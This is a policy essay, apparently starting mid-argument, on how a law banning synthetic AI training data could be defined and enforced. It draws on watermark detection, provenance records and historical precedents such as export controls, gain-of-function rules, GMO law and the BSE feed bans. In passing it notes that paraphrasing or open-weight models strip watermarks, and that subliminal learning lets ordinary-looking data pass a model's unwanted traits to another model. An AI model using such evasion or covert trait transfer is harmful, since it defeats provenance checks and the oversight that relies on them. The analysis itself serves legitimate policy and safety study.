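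Anthropic says the watermark may also be too faint to detect in facts and code, which leave the model little choice of words, and in a proofread essay, which contains only a few of the model's words. Rewriting every word removes the watermark. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose all the words, even though European law doesn't require one there. The watermark also can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, which a court would need to know under a share rule.

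Watermark coverage is growing. The AI Act's marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the Act gave older ones until 2 December. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to Information Age, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the code. Each company that uses its own key needs its own detector, so a regulator would have to query the detectors one by one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company has opened its detector to regulators and some other organisations in a private preview. It also warns that some older models may not mark their output reliably when the user changes the settings that control randomness, which developers often do to get more varied training data. Most AI text from before 2026 carries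 no mark and never will. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls how it picks its words and can leave the watermark out. The two models that generated much of the synthetic text for *K2-Horizon* are both open-weight.

An easier way to hide a text's origin is to have another model paraphrase it. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) notes that this erases most of the watermark signal. The paper proposes a watermark too weak to expose any single text but strong enough, over many texts, to show what share of a collection is marked. That would suit a cap on synthetic text across the whole training set, and it would not expose people who used a chatbot for a private letter.

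Provenance records store a file's history in signed metadata attached to the file. They can hold more information than a watermark, but they are easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that uploads, screenshots and format changes can strip them, and that no single technique is enough. OpenAI's checking tool draws no conclusion when it finds no mark. The European guidelines don't require providers to keep a full history of each piece of content, so a regulator can't rely on having one.

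An auditor can also test the model instead of the data. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) proposes that a trusted body give a document's owner a set of hidden marks, each made up of a cue and a reply. The owner puts one mark in the document and keeps the rest unused. An auditor later gives the model all the cues. If the model supplies the reply for the used mark and not for the others, it probably trained on the document. A provider could mark its own model's output this way to detect whether a competitor trained on it. The method cannot detect training on text that nobody marked in advance.

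Deliberate generation leaves better evidence, because producing trillions of tokens takes computing time, code, prompts and staff, and an inspector could demand to see the traces of each. A regulator with access to a company's files could probably tell within a few days whether it had used Constitutional AI. A ban enforced through ordinary inspections would therefore be strictest for teams that keep good records, as alignment teams generally do.

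### Should the offence require knowledge?

The sample ban doesn't mention what the developer knew. On a strict reading, anyone who trains on a recent copy of the web commits the offence, since even the good detector in the example lets 20,000 AI documents through. The only safe course would be to use text from before AI writing was common, which would also exclude everything people have written since.

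A legislature could soften this by punishing only developers who knowingly train on synthetic data. That would be fairer to those who scrape the web, but the ban would then fall almost entirely on deliberate generation. A team that has a model revise its reply to the wifi request knows that the revision is synthetic, while a developer who scrapes a billion pages without checking them doesn't know the origin of any particular page, even though the scraped pages are the ones that could cause collapse. The knowledge requirement would even discourage checking, because a developer who runs a detector and trains on the flagged pages anyway would be doing so knowingly.

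Courts in some countries treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which would help against a developer who refuses to check its data for AI text. That doctrine is hard to apply to web data, because every competent developer knows that a substantial share of recent pages contains AI text, but hardly any knows which pages. The statute would have to specify what the developer must know. Requiring only knowledge that the collection contains AI text would protect nobody, while requiring proof that the developer knew about a particular document would protect almost every scraper.

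A duty of reasonable care seems better for scraped text. The developer would have to run a detector of a certain quality, remove what it flags and keep a record of the results, but would not be liable for what the detector missed. The same duty could cover purchased data, such as refusals written by paid workers, some of whom secretly use a chatbot. Strict liability would make the developer an offender even if it didn't know about the chatbot, while a knowledge requirement would let it avoid liability by not checking. Under a duty of care, it would have to test a sample, though it would probably still miss some of the chatbot's work.

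Taking reasonable care also means discarding some human text. In the example, the developer throws away 16,000 human documents, which is only 2% of the human text, but real false alarms aren't spread evenly. With the free detector, a developer would lose more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages, including some of the minority language and local knowledge that people fear losing to model collapse. Commercial detectors flag far less human text, but a university might not be able to afford one for a large corpus.

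The penalty should also fit the quality of the evidence. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, warn against treating a detector's score as proof of authorship. In the worked example, one in twelve flagged documents was written by a human, which is far too many to convict someone of a crime based on a single text.

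A case about a whole data set can be much stronger. If a developer swears that humans wrote all 10,000 documents in a data set, a detector with a 2% false alarm rate should flag about 200 of them, give or take 14. If it flags 1,960, chance can't explain the result. The developer could still argue that its documents are unusual, perhaps because many are bilingual, so the detector's normal error rate doesn't apply. To rebut this, the regulator would need to run the detector on similar documents from before 2022, as Visokay and colleagues did with the web.

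## Past definitions that failed or had to be rewritten

Lawmakers often have to define a technique before they know what people will use it for. They did so for hacking tools, experiments on viruses, automatic diallers and genetically modified plants, and each definition had problems that a ban on synthetic training data could repeat. These four cases show how definitions can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

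### Hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some forty countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses. In December 2013 its members added controls on products connected with "intrusion software", aiming at companies that sell spyware such as FinFisher to governments. Just Security warned early on that the wording did not clearly separate such products from information about security flaws or from programs that update themselves.

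Under the agreed definition, intrusion software is designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out outside instructions. The controls applied to products specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology needed to develop it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

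This definition describes spyware accurately, but security researchers use the same methods. Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a hole in a German company's router. To prove the hole is real, she writes a short program that gets past the router's protections and runs her own command. That program is intrusion software, so an email telling the manufacturer how she built it could count as an export of controlled technology. Yet she could publish the same explanation for everyone, including criminals, because American export controls don't cover published information.

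In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, its proposed rules for carrying out the agreement. The rules would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The bureau confirmed that they covered unpublished research on security flaws and products for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own network. Officials would have presumed refusal for anything that included or supported a "zero-day" exploit, an attack on a flaw with no fix yet. The bureau estimated that an application form would take 58 minutes to complete, and said it did not know what impact the rule would have.

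Symantec, FireEye and other security companies objected that the definition covered ordinary protective products that "hook" into a system and modify its code, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The bureau tried to reassure them by publishing 32 answers to frequently asked questions, but these brought more objections. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* recounts that Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry in 2016 that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would seek changes to the agreement itself.

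The members failed to agree on a full solution that December, and the United States raised the matter again in 2017. BSA (2017), a software trade association, welcomed the chance to rewrite the controls so that they reached "only their intended targets". The negotiators brought in technical experts, including Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting security flaws, who described the result in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. In December 2017 the members exempted from the technology controls both reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it and sharing information to deal with an attack. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) described the lack of these exemptions as the most worrying gaps in the old text. The controls still covered commercial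 attack tools. The United States has applied the revised version since March 2022, with a further exception that allows most security products to be exported to most countries without a licence.

The comparison with training data is close, because training a safety filter also requires examples of the material it protects against. Anthropic trains its filters on harmful answers and disguised attacks that models wrote, and a ban that defines synthetic data by how it was made would cover those examples too. The sample ban would also be harsher than the 2015 proposal, which would at least have let the researcher in Ohio apply for a licence.

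The 2017 repair would be harder to copy because it depends on who receives the information. An official can check whether an email went to the router's manufacturer, but a developer that trains on its own model's failures both finds the flaw and fixes it, so there is no outside recipient whose identity would show good faith. An exemption for alignment would have to depend on what the developer intended the data to do, which is much harder to check than who received an email.

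### Experiments on viruses

The U.S. government (2014) described gain-of-function research as work that "improves the ability of a pathogen to cause disease". It acknowledged that such work helps scientists judge which viruses could start a pandemic and develop treatments, but worried that a pathogen could escape. On 17 October 2014, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped new funding for certain types of this research. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites a series of biosafety incidents at government laboratories as the reason.

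The pause covered experiments that could be expected to make influenza, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes this as a test of the researchers' intent. A question-and-answer document from HHS, the federal health department, instead describes a test of the resulting virus. Under the second reading, the pause could cover an experiment even if the scientist did not want to make a more dangerous virus.

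This mattered for MERS research. Ordinary mice don't fall ill with MERS, so researchers had no convenient animal for testing vaccines and drugs. One remedy is to pass the virus through mice repeatedly until it makes them sick. The pause applied to this work because it makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, even though a virus that adapts to mice may become less suited to people. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina who was working on such a model, was among the scientists who objected.

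HHS carried out the pause by stopping contract work outright and asking researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, according to figures its director, Francis Collins, gave in December 2017. The government was therefore willing to fund nearly half of the projects after a closer look. This doesn't prove the pause was a mistake, because its purpose was to allow that closer look, but the first definition was a poor guide to which experiments should stop.

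In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing proposals individually. The review applied to experiments that would create a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. Harm to mice was no longer enough to bring an experiment under the policy, which also excluded disease surveillance and vaccine development. A broader policy followed in May 2024, covering more pathogens and more kinds of experiment in two tiers of review, and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

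On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy and requiring agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The order's definition covers work on any infectious agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven results, such as resistance to useful drugs. Research on how bacteria become resistant, done to preserve those drugs, could easily meet the second condition. The order would then cover it if an official judged its potential consequences "significant".

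NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would terminate or suspend such work. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged did not. NIH leadership rejected the removals and ordered a temporary pause for the whole list, according to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. News reports said the list had dozens of projects, including research on tuberculosis. The deadline for a new policy passed in September 2025 without one.

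A company's lawyers would probably respond to a vague ban on training data as NIH's leadership responded to the order, by stopping anything that might fit. Both fields also face the dilemma that some protective work begins by making something dangerous. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to attack other models, is comparable to an enhanced virus, and so is a model without safeguards that writes examples of weapons instructions. A generated refusal is not comparable, because leaking it would harm nobody, while an escaped virus could start an irreversible outbreak. The history of gain-of-function rules therefore supports strict control of a few dangerous models more than a ban on all model-written training data.

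The NIH case is also of limited use as a guide to handling exceptions. NIH could consider 21 projects individually, but Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried many versions of a data set to fix one fault in one model. Regulatory review of each version would become the slowest part of alignment research.

### Automatic diallers

The U.S. Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricted calls from automatic dialling systems. It defined such a system as equipment able to "store or produce" the numbers it calls, "using a random or sequential number generator", and then to dial them. These machines caused problems because random dialling could reach emergency lines, and dialling consecutive numbers could occupy every line in a hospital or an office.

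Marketers then largely stopped using number generators, because lists of real customers worked better. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission responded by treating some equipment that dialled from lists as automatic diallers, but courts disagreed about whether the statute's wording allowed this. The dispute reached the Supreme Court through Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account but kept receiving automatic texts from Facebook about attempts to log in to one, and couldn't make them stop. Facebook had stored his number, perhaps from a previous owner.

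In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether "using a random or sequential number generator" applied only to "produce" or also to "store". If it applied only to "produce", any machine that stored numbers and dialled them would be an automatic dialler, including Facebook's system, which used no generator. The justices unanimously ruled for Facebook, holding that the phrase applied to both verbs. They relied partly on how a phrase at the end of a list is usually read, and partly on the fact that Duguid's reading would have made virtually every modern mobile phone an automatic dialler. Justice Sotomayor wrote that this would take "a chainsaw to these nuanced problems" when Congress had intended a scalpel, in a passage quoted in The Hill's *Supreme Court rules Facebook text alerts not akin to robocalls*.

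Duguid also argued that number generators were a "senescent technology", so Facebook's reading would leave the law with little to regulate. The Court replied that this might be true, but that it could not update the statute by rewriting it.

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo accused the Court of ignoring Congress's intent, and they promised a new law. In a statement quoted by the Press Herald, they said the justices would "only have themselves to blame" if their own phones now rang non-stop. Mintz's *Monthly TCPA Digest, July 2022* (2022) describes one early attempt, a bill to cover text messages and a wider range of equipment. In April 2026 members of both chambers introduced another bill, which would cover systems that dial numbers from a stored list one after another "without human intervention", according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Mullin, Durbin, Schakowsky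 Introduce Bicameral Bill to Crack Down on Illegal Robocalls* (2026). In May the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) still gave the 1991 definition as the law.

The decision did less damage than its critics feared in one respect. Shanor notes in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that the same act separately restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and that this restriction survived. The restriction depends on what the person answering hears, so a caller can't escape it by changing how the machine picks numbers.

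Definitions of synthetic data that name a technique are the most likely to fail in this way. New York's December 2025 wording defined distillation as supervised learning from a larger model to a smaller one. Developers already use methods that fit this definition poorly, such as NVIDIA's, in which the student model writes its own attempts and several specialised teacher models correct them. A court that followed the reasoning in Duguid's case would apply the words as written and leave any update to the legislature.

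The sample ban avoids this problem because it names no training method. Its clause covering anything an AI model generated "in whole or in part" would probably still apply to techniques not yet invented. But, like Duguid's reading, it does this by covering nearly everything. His reading would have included ordinary cell phones, and the sample ban includes an essay in which a model corrected a sentence. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* advises Congress to consider how specifically a new definition should describe the technology. If harmful and harmless users have the same equipment, any such description may cover either too little or too much.

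A definition's scope can also depend on whether a phrase at the end of a list applies to the whole list or only to the last item. Suppose a ban defined synthetic data as "any text, image, label, score or probability that an AI model produced". If the last five words apply only to "probability", every text ever written is synthetic. No sensible court would accept that reading, but a similar ambiguity in the definition of automatic diallers went unsettled for thirty years, until the Supreme Court ruled on it.

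### Gene-edited plants

The European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) defines a GMO as any organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material people have changed "in a way that does not occur naturally" through mating or recombination. A GMO needs a risk assessment and an authorisation before anyone may release or sell it. Legislators worried that a mistake might be impossible to undo because living things reproduce and cross borders.

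The definition depends on how a breeder made the plant. On its own, it would have covered mutagenesis, an established method in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds or plants, then keep the useful ones. The directive therefore listed "mutagenesis" as an exempt technique. The drafters did not describe it further, and at the time they hardly needed to.

Gene editing later let breeders cause mutations at chosen places in the DNA. In France, the farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other associations argued that the exemption should not cover these methods. They were particularly worried that crops that survive weedkillers could lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying. The French government answered that the risks came from the way farmers grew the crops, and that the new mutations resembled those that arise spontaneously or from radiation.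 A French court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the directive.

In its *Judgment of the Court* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that all mutagenesis produces GMOs, because radiation, chemicals and genetic engineering alter DNA in ways that don't occur naturally. The court had to interpret the directive's exemption for mutagenesis strictly because it was an exception to a protective law. The word "mutagenesis" alone didn't settle which methods the legislators meant, but the directive's preamble refers to techniques conventionally used in a number of applications and with a long safety record. Methods developed mostly since 2001 could not meet that description. The court added that these newer methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting a foreign gene, and that they let breeders produce modified varieties much faster.

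A plant with many random mutations caused by radiation therefore stayed exempt, while one with a single deliberate mutation needed full authorisation, even if breeders could have found the same mutation by chance. The judgment dismayed many plant scientists. In 2021 a European Commission study concluded that the GMO rules were unsuitable for plants made with some new techniques. EU laboratories later confirmed that no test can tell whether a DNA sequence came from editing, conventional breeding or nature, so inspectors couldn't enforce the distinction by examining the plants.

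The replacement is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). It exempts an edited plant from the GMO rules if the changes are of a kind that could also occur in nature or through conventional breeding. For targeted mutations, each substitution or insertion may be at most 20 nucleotides (DNA letters) long, while a deletion may be any length. A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may have at most three such changes, and the plant may have at most 20 for each copy of its basic genome, so a plant with two copies could have 40 and bread wheat, which has six, could have 120. The developer must show that the plant qualifies before releasing it. All other edited plants remain under the GMO rules, with some adjustments.

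Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* describes this as a shift from judging plants by how they were made to judging them by their genetics. The shift is only partial. Developers must still disclose their techniques, and organic farmers may not use edited plants even when these are equivalent to conventional ones. Edited plants that tolerate weedkillers don't qualify for the lighter rules because, according to the regulation, such crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet a crop that gained the same tolerance through radiation keeps its old exemption, so the new law still treats some identical plants differently.

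Some members of the European Parliament were expected to challenge the deal before the final vote, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026), but the Parliament adopted it in June. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover edited plants until then.

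A ban on synthetic data would produce the same kind of inequality. A developer could train on the sentence "Never mix bleach with ammonia, because the mixture gives off a poisonous gas" if a person wrote it but not if a model did, although the effect on the new model's weights would be identical. An inspector who had only the sentence couldn't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

Supporters of a ban have two arguments for regulating by origin that defenders of the GMO rules mostly lack. First, regulators can read an edited plant's DNA and compare the changes with the limits in the regulation, but nobody can check a data set that way. In experiments on subliminal learning, ordinary-looking lists of numbers passed on a teacher model's traits. Second, although identical data sets would have the same effect whoever wrote them, two that only look alike to a reviewer may not, and their origin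 can then be the only warning.

The other answer is scale. The European judges recognized, as their critics tend to overlook, that breeders could have obtained many edited plants by older methods, but not in such numbers or so quickly. Similarly, a person could have written any one of the 9.5 million conversations described in *K2-Horizon*, but no developer would have paid people to write them all. A legislature worried about the pace of AI development therefore has a reason to treat the whole collection differently from a single conversation. But that reason supports a limit on quantity, and a small alignment dataset could stay within such a limit.

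The European solution would also be difficult to apply to training data. Biologists have studied natural mutations long enough to propose and defend a limit of 20 nucleotides. Refusals and ethical advice have no comparable range of natural variation, so a rule exempting model-written text "equivalent to human writing" would leave courts to decide what equivalence means.

### How long the repairs took

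| Definition | Adopted | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | 2013 | Covered defensive research | New wording in 2017, applied in the United States from 2022 |
| Gain-of-function research | 2014 | Covered work on vaccines and treatments | New policies in 2017 and 2024, then a new definition in 2025 |
| Automatic dialler | 1991 | Named a mechanism that callers stopped using | None by May 2026 |
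| Genetically modified organism | 2001 | Treated identical plants differently | New law in 2026, to apply from 2028 |

Definitions take longest to fix when a legislature has to amend them, and AI developers change their methods much faster than that. Constitutional AI dates from 2022, deliberative alignment from 2024, and the work of Kutasov and colleagues on documents and ethical advice from 2026. All three could have appeared in even the four years that the Wassenaar members took to revise their text, and an outdated definition could have misclassified some of them.

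A legislature could let an agency update the definition instead. The EU's new regulation does this for the limits on mutations, but the European Commission must first publish a scientific report showing that the limits no longer match what occurs in nature or conventional breeding. Without such a condition, the rules can change with little warning. American officials could alter the rules on virus research without a vote in Congress, and laboratories that had prepared for the 2024 policy learned one day before it took effect that it would be replaced. An alignment team that spends months building a data set would have similar trouble planning around a definition that an official can rewrite.

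The American proposal on hacking tools did comparatively little harm because the Commerce Department published it as a draft. The department asked companies whether the rule would damage their "legitimate vulnerability research". They explained at length that it would, and the department withdrew the proposal before anyone in the United States needed a licence under it. Alignment researchers would have the same chance to object if a legislature published its definition of synthetic data well before the ban took effect and asked them which of their methods the ban would stop.

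## Past definitions that worked

Other definitions have held up much better. Governments used one to phase out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and another to almost eliminate mad cow disease in Britain. Denmark and the United States used two quite different definitions to take most industrial trans fat out of food. Not all of these were right the first time. The British ban on cattle feed initially let through so much banned material that tens of thousands of animals born after it caught the disease.

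### A list of chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once widely used as refrigerants and spray-can propellants. High in the atmosphere they release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and they listed the substances to be controlled. Defining the target as any substance that depletes ozone would have let every manufacturer argue about atmospheric chemistry. The current text, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, defines a controlled substance as one named in the annexes, whether pure or in a mixture, but excludes finished products. The limits therefore cover a drum of CFC-12, whose contents a customs laboratory can identify, but not a refrigerator with CFC-12 in its pipes.

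The limits apply to quantities. For each group of chemicals, a government works out its production as

$$P=\sum_i w_i\,(m_i-d_i-f_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of tonnes made of substance $i$, $d_i$ the tonnes destroyed by an approved method, and $f_i$ the tonnes entirely used up as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. The weight $w_i$ is the damage a tonne does to ozone compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8, then destroys 50 tonnes and turns 700 into plastic. The remaining 250 tonnes count as 250 × 0.8 = 200 tonnes of production. An earlier version of the same article, also on a UNEP page, does not deduct feedstock, so under it the country would have had to report 760 tonnes.

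The feedstock exemption makes sense because the reaction that makes the plastic consumes the CFC before it can reach the air. However, more CFC leaks out than the drafters assumed, and some scientists want to narrow the exemption. A similar exemption would suit a ban on synthetic data meant to keep the web clean, since a generated refusal that a developer uses in one training run and never publishes doesn't reach the web. It wouldn't work for a ban aimed at subliminal learning, where the harm comes from what the student model retains from training.

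The original treaty required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also included a procedure for tightening the limits, and the United Nations' *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol* records that governments used it at their second and fourth meetings, in 1990 and 1992. They first set 2000 as the end date for CFC production in richer countries, then moved it to 1996. Faster cuts to a listed substance bind every member without new ratification, whereas adding a substance to the list takes a formal amendment. Manufacturers still got plenty of notice. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from 1995, required developing countries to freeze their use of one group of CFC substitutes at the 2015 level from 2016.

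The same document doesn't count the pesticide methyl bromide when it is used for quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation. For other chemicals, governments could apply to keep producing small amounts for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. The report of the fourth meeting, a UNEP document, requires that the applicant has taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and that existing stocks, including recycled ones, are too small or too poor in quality to meet the need. A developer seeking a comparable exemption for alignment would have to show that human writing and existing data sets couldn't do the job. That would be hard for comparisons between answers, which people can make, and fairly easy for rollouts, because only the model can produce its own attempts.

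By the time of UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. Steinbrecht (2026) writes that their atmospheric concentrations have been falling since about 2000, but that the ozone layer needs another few decades to recover fully.

Because these gases mix into air that anyone can sample, governments don't have to rely on what factories report. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues found that atmospheric CFC-11 had declined only about half as fast since 2012 as before, although countries reported almost no production. The simplest explanation was about 13,000 tonnes of new emissions a year. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back. Nobody could detect secret use of synthetic data this way unless someone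 had marked the data beforehand.

### Feeding cattle to cattle

The closest precedent for a ban on recursive training is Britain's ban on feeding cattle the remains of other cattle. British farmers used to give cattle meat and bone meal, a protein supplement made from slaughterhouse waste that included those remains. In 1986 vets confirmed the first cases of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brain. One infected carcass could infect several animals through the meal, and their carcasses went into more meal. In July 1988 the government banned feeding protein from ruminants (cattle, sheep and similar animals) to ruminants, with an exemption for milk.

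In 2001 a minister gave the UK Parliament the number of confirmed cases by the animals' year of birth. Part of the table reads:

| Year of birth | Confirmed cases in Great Britain by March 2001 |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 36,876 |
| 1988 | 22,192 |
| 1989 | 12,652 |
| 1991 | 4,591 |
| 1993 | 2,454 |
| 1995 | 379 |

Cases fell by two-thirds between cattle born in 1987 and those born in 1989, so even the first ban greatly reduced infections. But more than 30,000 infected cattle, over a fifth of those with a known birth year, were born in 1989 or later. The last rows slightly undercount cases, because BSE takes about five years to show and some infected animals born in 1995 had yet to fall ill.

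The 1988 ban still let farmers feed the same meal to pigs and poultry. Mills kept handling it, and traces got into cattle feed. A milligram of infected tissue is enough to infect a calf, according to DAERA, Northern Ireland's agriculture department. *Classical BSE in Great Britain* (Alarcon, Wall and colleagues, 2022) reviews five studies from several countries that point to contamination from pig or poultry feed. One English study also linked the cases that followed the 1988 ban to areas with many pig farms relative to cattle.

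The government closed the gap in stages. In 1990 it banned the riskiest offal, such as brain and spinal cord, from all animal feed. In March 1996 its scientific advisers linked BSE to variant CJD, a new fatal brain disease that doctors have since diagnosed in 178 people in Britain. The government then banned mammalian meat and bone meal in feed for all farm animals, including horses and farmed fish, and a voluntary recall brought in 11,000 tonnes. In 2001 the EU extended the ban to nearly all processed animal protein.

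Of the 181,122 cases of classical BSE that Alarcon and colleagues count in Great Britain, only 178 were in animals born after July 1996. The international animal health body gave the UK its lowest risk rating, "negligible", in May 2025, according to Defra's *Cattle*, the agriculture ministry's page of surveillance statistics. Tests on 92,324 cattle in 2025 found no classical BSE. Occasional cases still turn up. Investigators of a 2021 case in Somerset suspected feed residue in a silo that had been used since the 1980s and never properly cleaned. FarmingUK's *Investigators unable to trace source of Scottish BSE case* (2026) reports that another cow tested positive in August 2026. Investigators identified three possible sources, including an old silo, but thought all of them highly unlikely.

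The 1996 definition describes the danger less precisely than the 1988 one, since feeding mammalian protein to pigs and chickens wasn't what made cattle ill. It worked better because mills no longer had to keep two kinds of meal apart, which made it easier to obey and to check. This is probably the best historical argument for a ban as blunt as the sample ban. Its sponsor could argue that any exemption, even one for alignment, will create a lawful supply of synthetic data that leaks into other training data, as pig feed leaked into cattle feed.

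In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad and colleagues named a form of model collapse after mad cow disease. MAD stands for "model autophagy disorder", and autophagy means self-eating. They trained image generators on pictures made by earlier generators and found that quality or variety declined over the generations unless each generation got enough fresh real data.

The comparison fails on that last condition. Contaminated feed stays unsafe when good feed is added, because a milligram is enough to infect. Adding human text to synthetic text limits collapse, so a small leak from an exempt use wouldn't undo a ban meant to prevent it. Developers can also test a data set or a model before they release anything, whereas a farmer couldn't tell that a calf was infected until years later. And farmers could feed cattle soya instead, but developers have no non-synthetic substitute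 for rollouts.

Subliminal learning resembles BSE more closely, because the material looks normal and a few thousand short examples can be enough to pass on a trait. Since 2021 the EU has allowed processed pig protein in poultry feed and poultry protein in pig feed, neither of which feeds a species to its own kind. A legislature could copy this by banning only the training of a model on the output of models with the same starting weights. Unfortunately, that would prohibit Constitutional AI but still allow a company to copy a competitor's model.

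### Two ways to ban trans fat

Food companies used to harden vegetable oil by bubbling hydrogen through it. Stopping partway produced partially hydrogenated oil, which is cheap, keeps well and makes good pastry. It also contains trans fat, which raises harmful cholesterol and lowers the protective kind. Denmark and the United States both set out to remove trans fat from food, but their laws define different things.

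Since 2003, Denmark has limited trans fat in food to 2 grams per 100 grams of fat, not counting what occurs naturally in meat and milk. Companies can use any process that keeps the product within the limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead regulated an ingredient, partially hydrogenated oil. FDA (2015) determined that experts no longer generally recognised these oils as safe for any use in human food, so companies could no longer add them without specific approval. It identified the oils by their iodine value, a laboratory measure of how much more hydrogen a fat can take up. A hydrogenated oil with a value above 4 counts as partially hydrogenated. At 4 or below, hydrogenation is almost complete and leaves hardly any trans fat.

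The two rules can give different results. A biscuit made with a trace of partially hydrogenated oil might satisfy the Danish limit but break the American rule. A refiner who overheats ordinary oil can create trans fat without adding hydrogen, and only the Danish limit covers that fat. Such cases are rare enough not to matter much, because nearly all industrial trans fat came from partial hydrogenation.

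Both countries got results. Stender and colleagues assembled the meal highest in trans fat that they could find in Denmark, made up of fast food, popcorn and biscuits. It contained about 30 grams of trans fat in 2001 and less than 1 gram in 2005. Restrepo and Rieger later estimated that the Danish limit prevented about 14 deaths from cardiovascular disease per 100,000 people a year, although their estimate depends on how well a weighted average of other countries represents Denmark without the law.

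The FDA estimates that average trans fat consumption in the United States fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012, years before the ban. Companies had to state the amount of trans fat on the label from 2006, and many changed their recipes rather than print a large number. The ban dealt with what was left, and it took effect slowly. According to FDA's *Trans Fat*, manufacturers had to stop adding partially hydrogenated oils for most uses by June 2018, and products already on their way to shops had until January 2021. FDA's *Revocation of Uses of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in Foods* (2023) confirms that the last old authorisations, some from before 1958, ended on 22 December 2023. FDA (2023) notes that some trans fat will always remain in food, since its rules address only artificial sources.

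The Danish and American rules differ more in enforcement than in results. A Danish inspector has to buy the food and analyse it, and may then have to work out how much of the trans fat came from butter. An American inspector can start by checking the factory's purchase records and the list of ingredients, which must name any partially hydrogenated oil, but these checks don't detect trans fat that comes from anything else. The World Health Organization recommends either approach. The EU adopted the Danish limit in 2019, and it took full effect in April 2021.

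The American inspector's method would work fairly well for data that a developer generates on purpose, because the company's files would show it. The Danish method would need a test that measures the harmful ingredient in a finished model, and nobody has such a test for most of the concerns behind a ban.

### Conditions for a workable definition

Five conditions seem to have helped in all three cases, though not equally:

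| Condition | Ozone chemicals | Cattle feed | Trans fat | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something to measure | Tonnes of a named chemical | Animal protein in feed | Grams in the fat, or an oil's iodine value | Good records for deliberate generation, poor evidence for web text |
| Close link to the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the developer uses it |
| Substitutes | Other refrigerants and propellants | Plant protein | Other fats and oils | For many written examples, but not for rollouts |
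| Revision | Built into the treaty | By new orders and laws | Hardly needed | Possible |
| Narrow exemptions | Feedstock, essential uses | Milk | Natural trans fat | Would have to depend on purpose |

The most serious gap is that the amount of synthetic data doesn't determine how much harm it does. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage no matter who releases it or why, so a government that cuts emissions reduces the damage. But model-written ethical advice made Claude less likely to misbehave, while lists of numbers from a model with an unwanted trait can make another model worse. A law that halved the use of synthetic data could therefore raise or lower the risk.

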